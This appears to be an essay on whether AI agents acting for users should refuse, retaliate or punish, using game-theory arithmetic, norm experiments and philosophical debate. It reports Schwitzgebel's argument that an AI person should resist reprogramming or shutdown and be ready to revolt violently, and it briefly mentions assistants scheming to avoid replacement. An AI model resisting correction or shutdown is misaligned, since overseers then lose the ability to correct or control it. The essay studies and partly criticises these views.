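Someone who doesn't want to be exploited can refuse to deal. In the trust game, an AI playing first gets 30 points if it ends the game. If it trusts its partner, it gets 70 points when the partner returns the trust and 0 otherwise. Trusting is therefore worthwhile only if at least about 43% of partners return trust. In the American sample 34% did, so an AI that trusted everyone would average 24 points, and its user would do better if it refused. In the Japanese sample 56% did, so the AI would average 39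 points and should trust.

Refusing in this way leaves the other person with the 30 points he would have had without the AI's offer, while retaliation would leave him with less. The distinction is less clear in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player can punish only by withholding cooperation, so tit-for-tat could count as either refusal or retaliation. It is also unclear in the ultimatum game, because refusing 2 dollars out of 10 costs the proposer 8. An assistant with a better offer elsewhere would refuse without any wish to punish. If it has no better offer, refusing costs the user 2 dollars, and the user should decide whether that is worth it.

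The user could, for example, tell the assistant never to accept less than 4. A selfish proposer who knows this will offer 4. People seem to need anger to make such a threat believable, but a program can simply follow the rule. The proposer must still believe that the rule exists, just as they would have to believe that a person was angry.

Ending a relationship deters better than a single refusal because the other party loses all his future gains from it. In the earlier repeated game, that prospect was enough to keep selfish players honest. But leaving after every apparent offence would end many relationships over misunderstandings, so a sensible assistant would ask for an explanation first. It may also be impossible to leave a landlord, an employer or the only supplier.

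Reporting to a human or an institution can deter cheating even in a single encounter. Suppose a platform holds a deposit of 40 points from the second player in the trust game and keeps it if he takes everything. He then ends up with 60 points by cheating and 70 by sharing, so he shares. The platform can hear his side, apply the same penalty to everyone and correct its mistakes. But it may be slow or biased, or ignore small losses, and an AI could misuse reports by exaggerating them or threatening to file them.

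These options won't always be enough. Someone might keep cheating an assistant's user in a situation the assistant can't leave and where no institution will act. Threatening a penalty might then be justified, but only to deter further cheating, which doesn't require the assistant to be vengeful. The argument from exploitation therefore supports making an AI's cooperation conditional, but not giving it a desire to see cheats suffer.

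### Predicting retaliation without wanting it

An assistant that negotiates for someone has to predict retaliation. Suppose it can propose keeping 8 dollars out of 10 for its client or splitting the money equally. In Falk and colleagues' experiment, 44% of responders refused the 8/2 offer when the proposer could have offered an equal split. At that rate, proposing 8/2 earns the client an average of 0.56 × 8 = 4.48 dollars, less than the 5 dollars from an equal split, which almost everyone accepts. An assistant that modeled people as selfish would propose 8/2 and cost its client about 50 cents on average.

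The assistant is calculating

expected payoff = chance that the responder accepts × client's payoff if she does.

The responder's anger affects the first factor, and the client's interests determine the second. The formula does not depend on whether the assistant itself would resent a low offer. Gal and colleagues' program made generous proposals in this way, without any reward for fairness or any wish to punish. An assistant that wished to punish might refuse 2 dollars on behalf of a client who would rather have the money.

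Even if the assistant learned to predict every refusal perfectly, that wouldn't settle whether it should respond to unfairness as people do, just as an accurate model of how a disease spreads isn't a reason to spread the disease.

Predicting a motive and acting on it could still be connected in practice. People often judge others by themselves, so a predictor with no anger might underestimate how angry others get. Developers can check for that by comparing its forecasts with what people do. For language models, the more serious danger is that they might act on the motives they predict, because they learn to predict people by producing text like theirs. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post on how to define human values for AI, describes a model trained only to predict text as a simulator of human characters, each with its own drives. The post suggests that when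 trained assistants scheme to avoid replacement, some of this behaviour comes from those human drives. A model that can write a convincing vengeful character might likewise start behaving like one. This risk calls for careful testing and does not make vengefulness desirable in an AI.

### What people accept from a machine

Whether people would object to a machine that punishes unfairness is a separate, empirical question. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied it in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, with 2,658 people from representative samples in the United Kingdom and the United States.

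The researchers used a method that Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber developed for measuring social norms. Participants rate how socially appropriate an action is on a four-point scale, and the ratings are converted to numbers from −1 to 1. Participants earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one, so they have a reason to report what they think most people believe rather than their own opinion.

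In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate each of 11 ways of dividing £10 was in a dictator game. Half rated the choices of a human dictator, and half rated those of a language model to which a human had delegated the decision. Both groups rated an equal split most appropriate. But participants rated the model's choice lower than the human's for the eight divisions that gave the recipient £7 or less. The gap was 0.21 for a gift of £4 and 0.20 for an equal split. For gifts of £8 or more, the differences could have been due to chance.

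In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it was to refuse each possible offer in an ultimatum game. They rated a language model's refusals of a human's offers about as appropriate as a human's refusals (z = −1.37, p = 0.171). Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted that people would object to the model's refusals, reasoning that people see machines as tools that shouldn't enforce norms.

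Participants rated a human's refusal of an offer as more appropriate overall when a language model had made the offer than when a human had (z = 5.00, p < 0.001). The difference came only from generous offers, which suggests that people weren't simply punishing algorithms. Ratings were 0.12 to 0.17 higher for offers that gave the responder more than half, and did not reliably differ for offers below half. Niszczota and Antoniou think people object when a model gives away too much of its user's money.

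The results on refusals by a machine do not establish that people accept machines that punish. Participants rated the model's refusals of the lowest offers slightly below a human's, by 0.06 to 0.11, and the experiment could have missed a small real difference. Even if people consider a machine's refusal no less appropriate than a human's, they may not consider either appropriate, since earlier research had found no clear norm for what responders should do.

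The model in the experiment also refused on behalf of someone who had delegated the decision to it, and the only penalty was the loss of the deal. A company could reasonably predict from these results that customers won't be outraged when an assistant turns down a bad offer. The results don't show that people would accept public shaming, secret penalties or an AI that punishes on its own behalf. They also may not apply outside the two countries, and Karpus, Shirai and colleagues' results from Japan are a reason to expect differences.

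Even a clear and universal norm would only show what people consider acceptable. People have often approved of punishments that were wrong, such as duels and public floggings. Approval gives an institution some legitimacy, and a developer choosing between defensible options has good reason to respect it, but approval can't make an option defensible.

### AI systems that might be persons

So far the AI has been acting for somebody else. *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) considers AI systems that matter morally in their own right. Schwitzgebel calls an AI a person if it has moral standing similar to a human's, perhaps because it is conscious and can suffer and flourish. He calls it safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals.

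Schwitzgebel argues that nobody should make an AI person safe and aligned, because a safe and aligned system can't reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression, as any person should be able to. His main example is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who is happy to sacrifice everything for the girl she serves. He thinks Klara lacks self-respect because she doesn't recognise that she matters as much as the girl does.

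He gives several reasons why self-respect matters. Suppose you see a train full of passengers in a mirror and think they all deserve respect. It would be odd to exclude one of them when you realise that it is you. He also compares AI persons to soldiers. A soldier who dies to save a child is admirable, but one who dies to save a child's left hand has undervalued his own life, and a fully safe AI would have to make both sacrifices.

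Schwitzgebel argues that an AI person with self-respect would quit if its working conditions became bad enough, would resist attempts to reprogram it or shut it down, and should be ready to revolt, even violently, if people oppressed it severely. This goes much further than refusing a bad offer, but the purpose is to stop the mistreatment, and someone can stand up for herself without wanting her oppressor to suffer afterwards. The argument therefore doesn't support returning harm for its own sake, even for AI persons.

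The argument applies only if the AI is a person, and Schwitzgebel doesn't expect anyone to settle which systems are persons within twenty years. He recommends that developers not create systems whose status is in doubt, and that those who want safe and aligned AI build systems they know lack humanlike moral standing. He would allow an exception if a safe and aligned AI person were the only way to save humanity.

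The philosopher Steve Petersen has compared AI servants to willing employees. He asks why we shouldn't design an AI that would choose to wash dishes for a living, if a human can reasonably choose the same. Schwitzgebel answers with the example of a man who has cleaned his university's cafeteria since the 1980s and likes the job. The man took the job because it suits him and would leave if that changed, whereas the robot Klara would never leave.

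Another defence of creating Klara is that she is happy and wouldn't exist otherwise. Schwitzgebel replies by imagining parents who have a child only on condition that they will painlessly kill it at nine. The child might be glad to have lived, but the parents have still done wrong. This shows that a happy life doesn't excuse everything, although killing a child is much worse than making someone content to serve. He accepts that classical utilitarians, who value only happiness and the absence of suffering, will probably remain unconvinced.

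Schwitzgebel's definition of safety is demanding. An AI could be free to refuse, quit and take its case to court, but never attack anyone. A committed pacifist lives by similar rules, and few people would say that she lacks self-respect. He could answer that she chose pacifism after considering the alternatives, whereas designers would have chosen it for the AI. That would be a reason to let AI persons reconsider their values, but it would not settle whether they should be ready to use violence.

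*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* rejects the idea that we could owe anything to an AI we build. It argues that moral concern evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, which have their own interests and can be allies but can't be made to share our interests. On this view, an AI is a tool, so extending moral concern to it is a mistake, and a dangerous one if the AI is powerful. Schwitzgebel is disturbed by the lack of self-respect in Douglas Adams's talking cow, which invites diners to eat it, while the post treats the cow as a model of successful alignment.

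The post uses "should" to mean what helps humans survive and reproduce, not what is morally right, so it doesn't answer Schwitzgebel's moral question. If a constructed being can suffer, its lack of evolutionary ancestors doesn't obviously make its suffering unimportant. But the post adds that people uncomfortable with building talking cows should never create AI agents capable of overpowering humanity, so both authors agree that not building such systems is one way to avoid the problem.

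If AI systems can be wronged, exploiting them matters even when no user loses money. *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* claims that robots built to befriend the people they care for are themselves wronged when they are exploited. That would be a reason to treat such robots better or not to build them, but not a reason to make them vengeful.

### One disposition in millions of agents

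An AI that takes revenge too readily could harm more people than a person with the same disposition, because its developer may copy that disposition into millions of agents. If a million agents each have 20 dealings a day, mistake an innocent act for a hostile one in 1% of them, and retaliate each time, they will harm someone without cause 200,000 times a day.

The mistakes would also affect some people more than others, because copies of one model tend to misread the same things, such as a blunt style of writing or an unfamiliar custom. Someone who offends one shopkeeper can go to another, but if one copy misreads a person's manner as an offense, all the other copies may do the same.

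Even a mild response, such as refusing to deal with someone, can do more harm when it comes from a widely used AI. A customer refused by one shopkeeper is only inconvenienced, but if every copy of the AI refuses him, the effect is a boycott, and he may have nobody to appeal to. The AI therefore needs stronger evidence than a person would before refusing to deal with him, and he needs a way to challenge the decision. If the AI reports him to an institution instead, a single hearing can correct a mistake everywhere.

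Exploitation also grows with the number of copies. A phrase that persuades one assistant to give a $5 discount will probably work on the others, and people will share it. But the developer can fix this weakness in every copy at once, which is impossible in a human population. Agents that share information can also refuse a known cheat without each losing money to him first. A large number of copies therefore makes it more important to protect AI systems from exploitation, but makes retaliation less necessary as a way to do it.

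Copies of an AI will also deal with each other. Two strict tit-for-tat players can keep retaliating after a single mistake. Among humans, forgiving people can interrupt some of these feuds, but if all the copies follow the same strict rule, none of them will be forgiving enough to do so.

People may also become less cooperative in response. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, found that merely knowing that others in their group might consult an AI made people contribute less to a public good and expect others to contribute less. Karpus and colleagues worry that machines could learn from people who exploit them to expect less cooperation, and then offer less. In their trust game, an AI that maximised its own points would stop trusting people once fewer than 43% returned its trust. It couldn't then find out whether people had changed unless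 it tried again.
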